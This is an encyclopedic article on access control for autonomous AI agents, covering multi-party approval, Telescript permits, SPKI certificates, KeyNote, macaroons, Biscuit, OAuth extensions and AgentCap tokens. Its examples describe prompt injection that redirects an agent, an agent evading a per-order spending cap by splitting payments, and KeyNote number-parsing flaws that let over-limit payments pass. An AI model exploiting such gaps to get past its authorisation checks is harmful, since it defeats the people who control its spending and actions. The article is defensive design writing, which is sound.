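# Multi-party authorisation and constraint-carrying permissions for autonomous software agents

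## What an agent's permission has to settle

Access control is the part of computer security that governs which people and programs may do what to which resources, such as reading a file, sending a message or moving money. In its simplest form, it is a yes-or-no check on one actor and one resource. Multi-party authorisation requires more than one authority to agree before an action goes ahead, such as two signatures for a large company payment. A constraint-carrying permission has limits built into it, such as a spending cap written into the credential that a program presents.

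Both ideas bear on software agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions themselves. Today an agent is usually a language model connected to tools such as a browser, a mail account or a payment service. Unlike a conventional program, which follows steps its author wrote down, an agent works out the steps as it goes, so the people who grant its permissions do not know in advance which actions they are permitting.

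### The ordinary check

A permission usually settles whether subject *s* may perform operation *o* on resource *r*. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, arranged the answers in a matrix. Each row is a "domain" (a program or user with its own set of powers), each column is an object, and each cell lists the operations the domain may perform on the object. Most cells are empty, so a real system stores only the non-empty ones.

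An access control list stores a column, so each object, such as a file, has a list of the principals who may use it and how. (A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a system can recognise, limit and record.) A capability stores one entry from a row. The program holds an unforgeable ticket that names the object and entitles the holder to use it. Lampson also gave each entry a "copy flag", which determines whether the holder may pass the access on. He pointed out that without the flag, nothing stops a badly tested subprogram from giving access away. Passing some of one's authority to another principal is called delegation, and it matters much more for agents than it did for the programs of 1971.

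In Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995), administrators attach permissions to roles and assign users to roles, so a newly hired pharmacist gets the permissions of the pharmacist role. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) note in *Role-Based Access Control Models* that a "user" could also be an autonomous agent such as a robot, but they set that possibility aside for simplicity. They also acknowledge that roles do not control the sequence of operations, such as the steps that turn a purchase requisition into a purchase order, so controlling the sequence requires another mechanism on top of roles.

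The value of the check depends on older design principles, most of which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object. Designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Least privilege means every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges the job needs, which limits the damage from an error. Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that nobody can finish it alone. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a clerk and a manager who must both take part in issuing a cheque. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar principle, a lock that needs two keys held by different parties, and give bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples.

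### When the software picks the route

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent designs, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an assistant that must write a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It can process the records on the local machine, or it can fetch a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose both plans produce an equally good report, but the second discloses far more. The second plan may still need every permission it uses, so an administrator who limits permissions to what that plan needs would have none to remove. Least privilege therefore has to start with the choice of plan. In their notation, if *A(π)* is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires and *G* is the set the user has granted, the agent should look for an adequate plan with *A(π) ⊆ G* before it asks anyone for more.

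An agent can use a fixed set of permissions for different purposes. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, point out that an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. The subject, operation and resource are the same in both cases, so a check on those alone gives the same result.

Shi and colleagues go further and use a proof to argue that fixed permissions cannot govern agents at all. They construct an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and performs a forbidden deletion only if that program halts. A verifier that could certify every such agent in advance would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The proof is sound, but it only concerns predicting what an agent will do. A component that waits for the deletion request can refuse it without predicting anything. The email case is harder for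 access control because the rule allows the request and the harm lies in its purpose.

### Confused deputies and injected instructions

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who isn't entitled to it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler installed in a system directory, with a licence to write files there because it kept usage statistics in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

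No component broke its rules. The compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and had no way to mark which of them a particular write relied on. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two. But some applications soon proved to need more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file were becoming unmanageable (Hardy's last written version had fourteen logical operators). He concluded that capabilities were the proper remedy. The compiler gets one capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging file, so a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on.

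Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, class it as a form of the confused deputy problem, because an email or web page has no authority of its own, but its author can use the user's authority through the agent. Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user permits an agent to send a report to the contact at a partner firm. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, which is evidence for a choice the user has already allowed the agent to make. A retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob, which would disclose the report more widely than the user allowed. Both the listing and the request reach the model as text in its context, and both are relevant to the task.

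Hardy's remedy helps only partly here. His compiler had fixed code, so a programmer could tie each ticket to the one line that ought to use it. In an agent, the model chooses which ticket to use, and the injected text can influence that choice. Separate tickets still limit what the agent can reach, but they do not establish whose wishes it is carrying out. In a narrative review that reports no experiments, Surapani and colleagues conclude that the model should propose an action and something outside the model should decide whether it is authorised. Most designs in this field take the same approach.

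Delegation from one agent to another makes the problem worse. Surapani and colleagues describe a lead agent that summarises the user's task and gives part of the summary to a second agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can confirm that the credential is genuine but cannot use it to check what the user asked for. Zhou and Zhang show that the details of a user's request can also be lost with a single agent. In their example, the user allows one summary to go to Alice, and the system records this correctly but then issues a credential that amounts to "may send mail". The mail service checks the credential correctly and would still send anything to Bob.

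### Adding three conditions

The access check is therefore not enough on its own, and designs in this field add one or more of three further conditions. Joint approval requires more than one authority to agree to an action, often through a quorum, in which any *k* of *n* named authorities are enough. A carried constraint is a limit bound to the agent's credential, so it applies wherever the agent uses that credential. Some tokens let each holder add limits before passing the token on. A host limit is a restriction set by the machine, browser, service or gateway through which the agent acts, such as a sandbox that blocks most network addresses. It applies regardless of what the agent's credential permits.

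Conditions like these are not new. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a user who wants a file to be changed only if two people agree, or opened only on weekdays between nine and four. They noted that standard file permissions could express neither condition.

Write *q* for one concrete request: a subject *s*, an operation *o*, a resource *r*, and the details, such as an amount and a recipient. The full condition is then a conjunction:

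```
allow(q)  =  access(s, o, r)
        AND  approvals(q) ≥ k(q)
        AND  every constraint carried by the credential holds for q
        AND  the host permits q
```

Here *approvals(q)* is the number of different authorities named in the rule who have agreed to this request. The number required, *k(q)*, depends on the request and can be zero. Joining separate regimes in this way has a precedent in Sandhu and colleagues, who wrote that where role-based control coexists with owners' permissions and security labels, the system allows an access only if all three allow it.

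Joining the parts of a permission with AND means that exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing another. Five approvals, for example, do not lift a spending cap. Each added part can only shrink the set of permitted actions, so it can also block legitimate work.

The protection depends on different parties controlling the permission's four parts. Typically an administrator sets the access rule, named people give the approvals, whoever delegates to the agent writes the constraints, and whoever runs the machine sets the host limits. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that requiring two keys prevents any single accident, deception or breach of trust from being enough to compromise the protected information, but this holds only while different parties hold the keys. If one administrator account can edit all four parts, an attacker has to compromise only that account.

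### A purchasing agent and four refused payments

For example, a company's purchasing agent has access to a payment tool for making payments from the purchasing account. The agent's credential caps each order at £5,000. Company rules require two approvals for a payment to a new supplier and none for an established one. The machine that runs the agent can reach only the addresses of payment services the company has vetted. Each request below satisfies three parts of the condition and fails the fourth.

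| Request | Access | Approvals | Carried cap | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £400 to an established supplier, out of the payroll account | **Fails**: purchasing account only | None needed | Within £5,000 | Listed address |
| £1,200 to a new supplier, with one approval | Holds | **Fails**: one of two | Within £5,000 | Listed address |
| £6,200 to an established supplier | Holds | None needed | **Fails**: £1,200 over | Listed address |
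| £900 to an established supplier that has moved to another payment service | Holds | None needed | Within £5,000 | **Fails**: unlisted address |

An ordinary access check would have stopped only the payroll request. The refusals also need different people to resolve them. A second approver has to approve the new supplier. For the £6,200 order, whoever issued the credential has to issue another with a higher cap. For the £900 payment, the operator of the machine has to add an address to the list.

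The parts also protect against different failures. If a thief copies the credential to another computer, the company's host limit has no effect there, because the thief's machine does not enforce it. The £5,000 cap is carried in the credential, so it still applies if the payment service enforces it. If the company mistakenly issues a credential with no cap, the address list on the agent's own machine still limits where the money can go.

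Some bad payments get past all four. Suppose the agent reads a forged invoice for £4,900 in the name of an established supplier, with a new bank account at a listed payment service. The amount is under the cap and the address is on the list. If the payment tool identifies suppliers by name, it treats the forger as established and the request needs no approvals, whereas if it identifies them by bank account, it treats the forger as new and the request needs two approvals. Zhou and Zhang point out more generally that checking a rule correctly doesn't help if the resource or the recipient has been described wrongly.

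The cap applies to each order, so an agent can avoid it by splitting the £6,200 order into two of £3,100. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar problem in which a user authorises the purchase of one item and the lead agent delegates to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one item. Together they can buy two items without either exceeding its limit. Enforcing a limit on the whole task requires a shared record, because a number written into each agent's credential cannot do this alone. Before each purchase, the system has to check what remains and reserve it in one indivisible step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last item.

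### Standing permission and the authorisation of one request

The purchasing agent has a standing permission to use the payment tool. This permission existed before any particular order and remains afterwards, whereas the two approvals for a new supplier authorise a single request. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority for a task under stated conditions, from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation that allows a sensitive operation or widens the grant.

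Much of the trouble with agents comes from treating a standing permission as approval for each individual request. Surapani and colleagues give the example of OAuth, a widely used protocol that lets a user authorise one service to act for them at another. The OAuth permission `email.send` does not encode the recipient, the content or the task, so an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for the message it is about to send. They favour just-in-time authority, which the system issues only when a specific action requires it. Under their proposal, the agent requests this authority with a credential that only proves its identity, and the system issues the authority separately after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call.

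A request can also outlive its authorisation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order is authorised and then queued. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A worker that treats everything in the queue as already approved will carry out an order that the current limit forbids. Shajari's design numbers each version of the agent's authority, so that an order authorised under version 41 fails at the point of execution once version 42 is in force, and has to go through the whole check again. This applies the principle of complete mediation at the moment when the action takes effect. Shajari tested the design in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker, which shows that it can work in one trading set-up but shows little about other fields.

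Even a check at that moment can miss what has already happened. Suppose the purchasing agent sends a payment and the connection times out. The payment may have gone through, in which case a second attempt pays twice. The standard protection is to keep the same identifier across attempts so that the payment service can recognise the repeat. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent can defeat this protection without malice if it responds to a timeout by making a new plan, splitting the payment or switching to another tool, because the new attempt no longer carries the old identifier. Revoking the agent's permission then blocks further attempts but doesn't show whether the first payment went through. The system has to check with the payment service and, until it gets an answer, should treat the money as possibly spent.

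## Two designs from the 1990s, Telescript permits and SPKI certificates

Two designs from the 1990s built some of these conditions into the permission itself. Telescript was General Magic's programming language for agents, the company's name for programs that moved between computers while running. Its designers worried that strangers' programs would use up a server's resources. SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) was a format for signed certificates that pass authority from one cryptographic key to another. Its designers wanted people to be able to pass on authority without going back to the resource's owner each time.

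### Agents, places and regions

In a remote procedure call, one computer asks another to carry out a single step and waits for the answer. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) gives the example of a user who wants to delete old files from a server. The user's computer asks for the list of files and then sends a separate request for each deletion. With replies, deleting *n* files takes 2(*n* + 1) messages. Telescript instead let the user's computer send a program, called an agent, to the server in one message. The agent would then check the dates and delete the old files there. White, who was Telescript's architect, thought this would suit the slow and expensive wireless networks of the time, because the user's device could stay disconnected until the agent came back.

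The server's owner then has a stranger's program running on the machine. Telescript dealt with this by having an interpreter, called the engine, execute every agent's instructions. An agent always occupies a place, such as a ticket shop, which is itself a running program that offers a service. A region is all the places on engines that one person or organisation operates. General Magic's *Telescript Language Reference* (1995) gives AT&T's PersonaLink network as an example of a large region and one user's handheld communicator as an example of a small one. Each agent and place has an authority, the person or organisation responsible for what it does.

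An agent travels by executing the `go` instruction with a ticket that describes its destination. If it crosses into another region, the region it is leaving must prove the agent's authority to the region it is entering, which otherwise turns the agent away. The destination place can also refuse entry. In White's example of a warehouse, the place compares a visitor's authority with its own before handing over the catalogue, and visitors with a different authority get a reference that lets them read prices but not change them. This is an ordinary access check that the warehouse's programmer has to write, and it is separate from the permit each agent carries.

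### What a permit limited

General Magic said permits were mainly meant to stop programs from using more computing and communication resources than intended. A permit has yes-or-no entries for actions such as travelling, sending out clones, creating other agents and charging other programs for services. It also has numerical entries for a maximum lifetime in seconds, a maximum size in bytes and an allowance of "teleclicks", the unit in which programs paid for services. A blank numerical entry means no limit.

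Three lasting permits apply to an agent at any moment. The native permit comes from the agent's creator and stays with the agent for life. The region and the place each add a permit when the agent arrives, and these lapse when it leaves. The engine combines the three entry by entry. Where two permits give different numbers, the smaller applies, and where one is blank, the other's number applies. An action is forbidden if any of the permits forbids it. White likewise states that an agent can exercise a capability only to the extent that all three permits grant it.

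For example, suppose a user sends an agent to a shop in another company's region, with these permits:

| Entry | Native | Regional | Local | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create other agents | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lifetime | 7 days | 1 day | No limit | 1 day |
| Allowance | 1,000 teleclicks | No limit | 400 | 400 |
| Size | 50,000 bytes | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |

When one program calls another, the engine normally applies the permits of the "sponsor", the program under whose authority the call runs. If a visiting agent requests the warehouse's catalogue, the visitor is the sponsor and the work counts against the visitor's allowance. The compiler in Hardy's story had no record of whose authority each step relied on. For lifetime, the engine instead applies the lowest limit among all the programs in the chain of calls.

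If the agent in the table tries to create another agent, the engine refuses and raises an error that the agent's own code can handle. If it tries to spend a 401st teleclick, the engine terminates it. Before destroying the agent, the engine gives the programs it was dealing with a chance to clean up, which draws on their owners' permits. But anything the agent had found out for its user is lost.

An agent can guard against this by imposing a temporary permit on itself, because exceeding a temporary limit only raises an error. White's shopping agent allows itself 90% of its lifetime and allowance and keeps the rest for the journey home. However, his code calculates the 90% from the agent's permit at home, before it leaves. If the home place sets no limits, the agent in the table would set its temporary limit at 900 teleclicks and be destroyed when it exceeded the shop's limit of 400. Telescript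 lets an agent avoid this by listing on its ticket the permits it wants at its destination and checking on arrival whether it got less than it asked for.

Permits also stopped an agent from increasing its budget by creating helpers. A new agent's native permit could not exceed its creator's current permit, and the engine deducted the new agent's allowance from the creator's. If an agent with 1,000 teleclicks gave 300 to a helper, it had 700 left, so the two together could not spend more than the original 1,000. However, General Magic warned that travel could, in rare cases, accidentally duplicate an agent. If both copies kept the allowance, they could spend it twice.

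Teleclicks did not limit everything an agent might spend. In White's example, the price the client is willing to pay is an ordinary variable in the shopping agent's own program, and the engine does not enforce it. This was reasonable when a programmer had written out every step the agent would take, but a bug in the agent could cause it to exceed the price limit.

The native permit also depended on the host being honest. The permit travelled with the agent, but the destination's operator controlled the engine that enforced it and could alter that engine to ignore the permit. In *Mobile agent security and Telescript*, Tardo and Valente (1996) of General Magic judged the security features sufficient for a first generation of applications, "subject to certain operating restrictions". They described the safe hosting of arbitrary, previously unseen programs as the ultimate goal.

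### Why Telescript failed

Pen-Based Computing's *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* lists AT&T, Matsushita, Motorola, Philips and Sony among the companies developing products with Telescript, and Apple among its licensees. AT&T launched PersonaLink, the first network to run it. But according to Spellbound Productions' *Back to the Future*, the handheld devices did not sell, other manufacturers did not adopt the language, and AT&T shut PersonaLink down. The public Internet was also growing quickly, and about a year after Telescript's launch, Pen-Based Computing interviewed White about how Telescript would fit in with the Web.

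Nothing in these accounts suggests that permits contributed to the failure. The Spellbound Productions essay praises them and recommends that today's developers adopt something similar. But its author took part in General Magic's work and is arguing for the design, so the essay is weak evidence on whether permits put off developers or operators. The product's failure did end the use of its permits, because a permit could be enforced only on a machine with a Telescript engine.

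### Authority in a signed certificate

SPKI relied on digital signatures rather than requiring every computer to run the same interpreter. A keyholder makes a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) set out the design as an experimental protocol for the Internet. Lampson, who had drawn up the access matrix in 1971, was a co-author.

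Most earlier certificates tied a key to a person's name. Ellison and colleagues argued that a name rarely settles what a program needs to know, which is whether the keyholder may do something. A system that uses names needs one certificate to link the permission to a name and another to link the name to a key, and an attacker who subverts either issuer can get in. An SPKI certificate links the permission directly to the key. It has five fields:

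- The issuer is the key that grants the authority.
- The subject is the key that receives it, or a group of keys.
- The delegation flag is true if the subject may pass the authority on, and false otherwise.
- The authorisation describes what the subject may do, in terms that each application defines for itself.
- The validity field gives a start date and an end date.

Every chain of certificates begins with an entry in the resource owner's own access control list. The entry has the same fields as a certificate, with "Self" as the issuer, but needs no signature because it never leaves the owner's machine. Ellison and colleagues give the example of a firewall protecting a United States military network. Its list has a single entry, for the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign certificates for theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission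 to use one protocol, without the right to pass it on. The firewall doesn't need a list of everyone in the armed forces, or rules about who may edit such a list.

To check a chain, a program combines its certificates two at a time. Ellison and colleagues call this reduction:

```
<I1, S1, D1, A1, V1>  +  <I2, S2, D2, A2, V2>

    =  <I1, S2, D2, A1 ∩ A2, V1 ∩ V2>

provided that  S1 = I2,  D1 = true,  and neither intersection fails
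```

The key that received authority in the first certificate must have issued the second, and the first certificate must allow delegation. The combined result omits that key, runs from the later start date to the earlier end date, and covers only what both authorisations allow. If one certificate allows file transfers anywhere on a server and the next allows them in one directory, the result covers that directory. Authorisations can also contain ranges of numbers. A range of 30 to 39 and the value 26 do not overlap, so a chain containing both fails.

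Each step is an intersection, so nobody can pass on more authority than they received. Narrowing authority at each delegation is called attenuation, and later tokens such as macaroons also use it.

The delegation flag was a compromise. Some members of the group saw no point in any control, because a keyholder who may not delegate can still lend out the key or sign requests for someone else. Others wanted a number limiting how many times the authority could be passed on. The group rejected the number because nobody could predict the right depth, and because a depth limit would not stop a keyholder from delegating to any number of people at the same level. The flag relies on keyholders valuing their keys too much to lend them, or on hardware that stops them from copying the keys.

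### Two managers out of three

A certificate's subject can also be a "threshold subject", which names *n* keys and requires any *k* of them to act together. Conceptually, each key receives a 1/*k* share of the authority. The *k* keyholders show their agreement by delegating their shares to the same key.

Suppose a company's payment service requires two of three managers, Asha, Ben and Carla, to empower a purchasing agent. Asha and Carla each sign a certificate for the agent's key:

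| Source | Issuer | Subject | Delegation | Payments from the purchasing account | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service's own list | Self | 2 of Asha, Ben, Carla | True | Up to £10,000 | 1 January to 31 December |
| Asha's certificate | Asha | Agent | False | Up to £5,000 | 1 March to 30 June |
| Carla's certificate | Carla | Agent | False | Up to £8,000 | 1 April to 30 September |

The service first makes a copy of its own list entry for each manager, with that manager as the only subject. It then reduces the copies separately:

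```
Asha's copy  + Asha's certificate
    = <Self, Agent, false, up to £5,000, 1 March to 30 June>

Carla's copy + Carla's certificate
    = <Self, Agent, false, up to £8,000, 1 April to 30 September>

Ben's copy   = null
```

Two copies now have the same subject and the third is null, so the threshold is met. The service intersects the two results:

```
<Self, Agent, false, up to £5,000, 1 April to 30 June>
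```

The agent may therefore make payments of up to £5,000 from April to June. Carla would have allowed £8,000, but the lower limit applies. If she had signed a certificate for a different agent's key, the two copies would have ended with different subjects and neither agent could have paid anything. If both managers had set the delegation flag to true, the agent could have signed a certificate for a helper program. Even if that certificate had been for £20,000, the helper's limit would have been £5,000.

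The managers have agreed to a standing permission, and neither sees the individual payments. The £5,000 limit applies to each payment, and certificates don't keep a running total. An agent that paid £5,000 every day would spend £455,000 over the 91 days without breaking the rule. In Telescript, by contrast, the engine deducted each charge from the agent's allowance.

Since each SPKI application defines its own authorisations, the managers could limit the agent more tightly by signing certificates that each cover a single invoice and expire within the hour. The service would still have to record that it had paid the invoice. A certificate can also require a fresh online confirmation for each decision. Ellison and colleagues intended this to check that the certificate was still valid, but whoever answers could also keep a total of the agent's spending and refuse once it reached a limit.

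Withdrawing authority under SPKI can take time. An issuer can publish a list of revoked certificates, but each list has fixed dates and the issuer may not replace it early. If Asha changes her mind at noon and the current list runs until midnight, the agent can keep paying until midnight. Ellison and colleagues preferred this to letting a certificate's validity depend on whether a new list had arrived, because an attacker could then prevent a revocation by blocking the new list. They left the length of the interval to the issuer, who has to weigh the losses that might occur before it ends.

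Thresholds can also protect the list at the top of the chain. In one example, any three of seven root keys can grant ordinary permissions, but changing the list takes five. The holders can then replace a lost or stolen key without giving any one person control of the list.

### KeyNote's thresholds

KeyNote, which Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1999), in *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2*, published in the same month, has similar thresholds. A program asks KeyNote whether to allow an action, and KeyNote answers from a set of short written rules and signed credentials. The managers' rule could look like this, with names standing in for their keys:

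```
Authorizer: "POLICY"
Licensees:  2-of("asha", "ben", "carla")
Conditions: @amount <= 5000;
```

In KeyNote, several people can request the same action together, which Blaze and colleagues say allows for "two person control". Asha and Carla could jointly request one payment of £1,200, and the agent would have no authority left over. They could also delegate to the agent in advance, as in SPKI.

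The conditions test details that the application supplies, such as the amount. KeyNote treats a missing or unreadable number as zero, so if the application supplies the amount as "GBP 6200", the rule above compares zero with 5,000 and the payment passes. KeyNote also rounds fractions down when converting a value to a whole number, so a payment of £5,000.99 passes too. The policy's author can catch the first error by also requiring an amount above zero and the second by comparing decimals, but only if they know how KeyNote reads numbers.

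Removing a rule or credential from KeyNote's calculation can never make the answer more permissive. This is useful on an unreliable network, because a lost message may block a legitimate payment but can't authorise a bad one. It also means that Ben can't veto a payment once Asha and Carla have agreed, because no statement he adds can change the answer. He has no veto in the SPKI example either, because the agent chooses which certificates to present and needs only two. A company that wants any manager to be able to stop a payment needs either a rule that requires unanimous approval or a separate way to object.

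### The missing conditions

Telescript combined constraints carried by the agent with limits set by the host. The agent's creator, the region and the place could each forbid an action, and they set their limits when the agent was created or when it arrived. But a permit had no entry for a quorum, such as two of three people agreeing to a particular purchase. A shop that wanted such a rule had to program it into the place, just as the warehouse programmed the rules for access to its catalogue.

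SPKI combined joint approval with constraints carried in the certificates. The owner of the payment service could also lower the £10,000 figure in its own list, which would narrow every chain that started there. That protects the payment service, but none of the five fields describes the machine the agent runs on, so a thief who copied the agent's key could use it from anywhere. An application could define an authorisation that names a particular machine, but the service would still need separate evidence of where the request came from.

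In SPKI, the checking program also has to combine different kinds of permission. Ellison and colleagues discuss a web server that needs one permission to make encrypted connections and another to use its domain name. Certificates can establish each permission, but the rule that the server needs both is in the browser's code. Similarly, a company that wanted to add a host limit to the managers' certificates would have to write that requirement into the payment service.

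## Tokens that carry their own limits, from macaroons to AgentCap

SPKI certificates could narrow authority at every step, but few web services adopted them. Most used bearer tokens instead, such as browser cookies and API keys, which give their full authority to anyone who holds them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, proposed a bearer token that any holder can restrict before passing it on. They wrote that macaroons' only real advantages over systems such as SPKI are efficiency and ease of adoption. With macaroons, an agent that hands part of a job to a helper can narrow the helper's token without asking the service that issued it.

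### How a macaroon gathers restrictions

A macaroon relies on HMAC, a keyed hash function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Anyone with both can recompute the value, but nobody can work out the key from the value. The issuing service hashes an identifier with a root key that it keeps secret, producing the macaroon's first signature. To add a restriction (a "caveat"), a holder hashes its text, using the current signature as the key. The result replaces the old signature, which the holder does not pass on.

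Suppose a payment service issues a macaroon to the company with the purchasing agent. The service restricts it to the purchasing account, the company adds a cap of £5,000, and the agent adds a supplier's name before giving the macaroon to a helper program:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "p-81")                       K is the service's root key
s1 = HMAC(s0, "account = purchasing")       added by the payment service
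s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 5000")             added by the company
s3 = HMAC(s2, "supplier = Harlow Paper")    added by the agent
```

The helper receives the identifier, the three restrictions and `s3`. When the helper requests a payment, the service uses the identifier to find `K`, repeats the four hashes and compares the last result with `s3`. If they match, the service checks each restriction against the request.

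To pay someone else, the helper would have to delete the supplier restriction and present `s2`, which it never received and can't calculate from `s3`. If it changed 5000 to 50000, the signature the service calculates would no longer match `s3`. It could add a fourth restriction, "amount <= 20000", with a valid new signature, but an order for £6,200 would still fail because every restriction has to hold.

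The supplier restriction binds only those who receive the narrowed version. The agent still has `s2`, so an attacker who takes over the agent isn't limited to Harlow Paper. As with any bearer token, a thief who copies the helper's macaroon can use it unless one of its restrictions prevents this. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a macaroon that works only from one network address, which the service can check when the request arrives.

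Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also forge one, so only the issuing service can safely check it. SPKI's public-key signatures avoided this. Like the limit in the SPKI example, the macaroon's cap applies to each payment, so the service has to keep any running total itself.

### Requiring another authority's statement

A third-party caveat makes a macaroon useless without a statement from another authority. The statement is itself a small macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues call a discharge. Suppose the company wants a manager to approve each payment to a new supplier and runs an approval service for this. Starting from the macaroon with signature `s2`, the process works like this:

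1. The company creates a fresh key, `c`, and sends it to the approval service with the condition "a manager has approved". The approval service encrypts both so that only it can read them, and returns the result.
2. The company adds this encrypted message to the macaroon, along with a copy of `c` encrypted under `s2`. It hashes both into a new signature, as with any other restriction.
3. The agent sends the encrypted message to the approval service, which recovers `c` and asks a manager. If the manager agrees, the approval service issues a discharge with `c` as its root key.
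4. The agent ties the discharge to its own macaroon, for example by hashing their two signatures together, and sends both to the payment service.
5. The payment service recomputes the macaroon's hashes from `K`. This gives it `s2`, which it uses to decrypt `c` and check the discharge.

The payment service doesn't have to contact the approval service or identify which manager agreed. Step 4 protects against phishing. If the agent sent an untied discharge to a fraudulent site, the site could use it with a macaroon of its own that required the same approval.

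The condition in step 1 doesn't include an amount or a supplier. An agent that obtained approval for a £1,200 payment could therefore use the same discharge for a £4,900 payment until it expired. The approval service can prevent this by adding restrictions to the discharge, such as the invoice number, the exact amount and a five-minute expiry. The payment service then checks those against the request too. Macaroons allow, but do not require, effect binding, which means tying an approval to the exact action that will run.

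The company can require approval from two particular managers by adding a caveat for each. A rule such as "any two of three" is harder to express, because every caveat has to hold. The simplest solution is to have the approval service count the approvals and issue one discharge, but the payment service then relies on that count. With SPKI's threshold subjects, the payment service could check the managers' signatures itself.

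### Biscuit

Biscuit keeps the macaroon's one-way narrowing but uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to forge one. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a macaroon's restriction is basically a string of bytes, so each developer has to design a way to write and test conditions. Biscuit instead provides a logic language based on Datalog, which can also express roles, hierarchies and delegation. According to the documentation of Biscuit's Haskell library, the issuer signs a first block of facts and rules, and later blocks can only restrict it. A holder can also seal the token so that nobody can add more blocks. Some designers have since used Biscuit for agents. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system by Prakash that uses it when authority passes through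 several agents, and reports that the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks in its tests.

### Extending OAuth or narrowing tokens offline

In OAuth, a central authorisation server issues the tokens, and two extensions help with delegation. Token Exchange lets the purchasing agent send its token to the server and request a narrower one for its helper. The new token can record the chain of parties acting for the user, and a separate entry can limit who may act for whom. Rich Authorization Requests replace a broad permission such as `email.send` with a structured description of the access, which can include separate fields for a payment's amount and payee.

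*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that these extensions leave the application to work out how far authority should shrink at each delegation, forbid harmful combinations of permitted operations, and take account of what the agent has already done. A record that the user authorised the agent and the agent authorised the helper is useful after an accident, but the helper's token may still be as broad as the agent's. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it, while an agent may think of actions that nobody listed. It proposes keeping delegations in a live graph and consulting it at each request, so that a condition such as "only on secure hardware" applies at the moment of use.

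The argument for extending OAuth is that companies already use it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that existing OAuth arrangements work well when one organisation controls both the agents and the tools. Token Exchange keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler, but each delegation requires an extra request to the server. South considers macaroons and Biscuit better suited to decentralised networks, where an agent may need to create a token for a helper without contacting the original issuer. However, work on revoking such tokens and fitting them into existing web standards is unfinished.

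The two approaches can also be combined. In a presentation, Madden (2024) showed macaroons that carry ordinary OAuth fields as restrictions. If a holder adds an earlier expiry time, the earlier time applies. He also listed the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. For the purchasing agent, a central server is probably enough while its helpers belong to the same company. Offline narrowing becomes more useful once a helper belongs to another company, but that company's services then have to be able to interpret the restrictions.

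A shared format might help with this. *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) proposes one. It is an Internet-Draft, submitted independently, that is not an Internet standard and expires on 10 March 2027. The signed envelope contains a mandate listing the permitted actions, constraints such as a maximum value per transaction, and a period of validity. If a service does not recognise a constraint, it must reject the envelope unless the issuer marked that constraint as optional. A delegated envelope may not add actions, raise a maximum or extend the dates. The draft also defines stricter conditions for individual transactions. These exclude running totals because Kroehl wants any two services to reach the same verdict from the same mandate and transaction, which would be impossible if each kept its own count.

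### AgentCap's tokens

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new token when the agent proposes a tool call, so the agent doesn't hold broad permission for a whole session. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between language models and tools. A wrapper receives the proposed call, and a policy engine, not the model, decides whether to issue a token. A gateway then checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

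An AgentCap token has thirteen fields. The example below is for paying a bill, with the action, resource, lifetime, budget and related rules taken from the published banking policy:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | T-204 |
| Agent | Purchasing agent |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | `bank_account/transfers` |
| Declared intent | `pay_bill` |
| Session | Session 17 |
| Trust score at issue | 0.8 |
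| Time of issue | 10:00:00 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | `get_balance` |
| Groups for forbidden combinations | `financial_write` |
| Audit record | A-611 |

The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. AgentCap has not placed the agent in a sandbox.
2. The requested capability is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments come from an acceptable source.
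4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score reaches the required threshold.
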